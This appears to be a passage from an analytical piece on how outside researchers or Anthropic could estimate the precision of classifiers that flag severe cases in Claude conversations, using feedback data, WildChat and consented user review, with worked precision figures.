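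A practical first step would be to read the severe flags among the feedback conversations. Sharma and colleagues had already run their classifiers on more than 500,000 of these to study trends over time. A larger share of the flags would probably be correct there than in ordinary use, because feedback conversations seem to contain more real cases. The first filter kept 21.6% of them, compared with 7.35% of ordinary conversations. Suppose both groups have a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a sensitivity of 80%, but severe cases are three times as common in the feedback conversations. If 34% of flags were correct in ordinary use, 61% would be correct among the feedback conversations.

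Outside researchers could run the published rating instructions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models, and read the conversations the classifier flags. Anthropic's partners tested their own questions on WildChat in the same way. But people in WildChat use AI more casually and creatively than Claude users do, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

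Anthropic could also ask a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose the company asked 300 users with severe flags, 100 agreed, and reviewers confirmed 80 of those flags. The share of correct flags among all 300 could then be anywhere from 27% to 93%, depending on how many of the 200 unread conversations were flagged correctly. The company would need to ask users without flags too, so that a request didn't reveal that a program had judged someone deluded. Including their conversations would also help keep the review blind.
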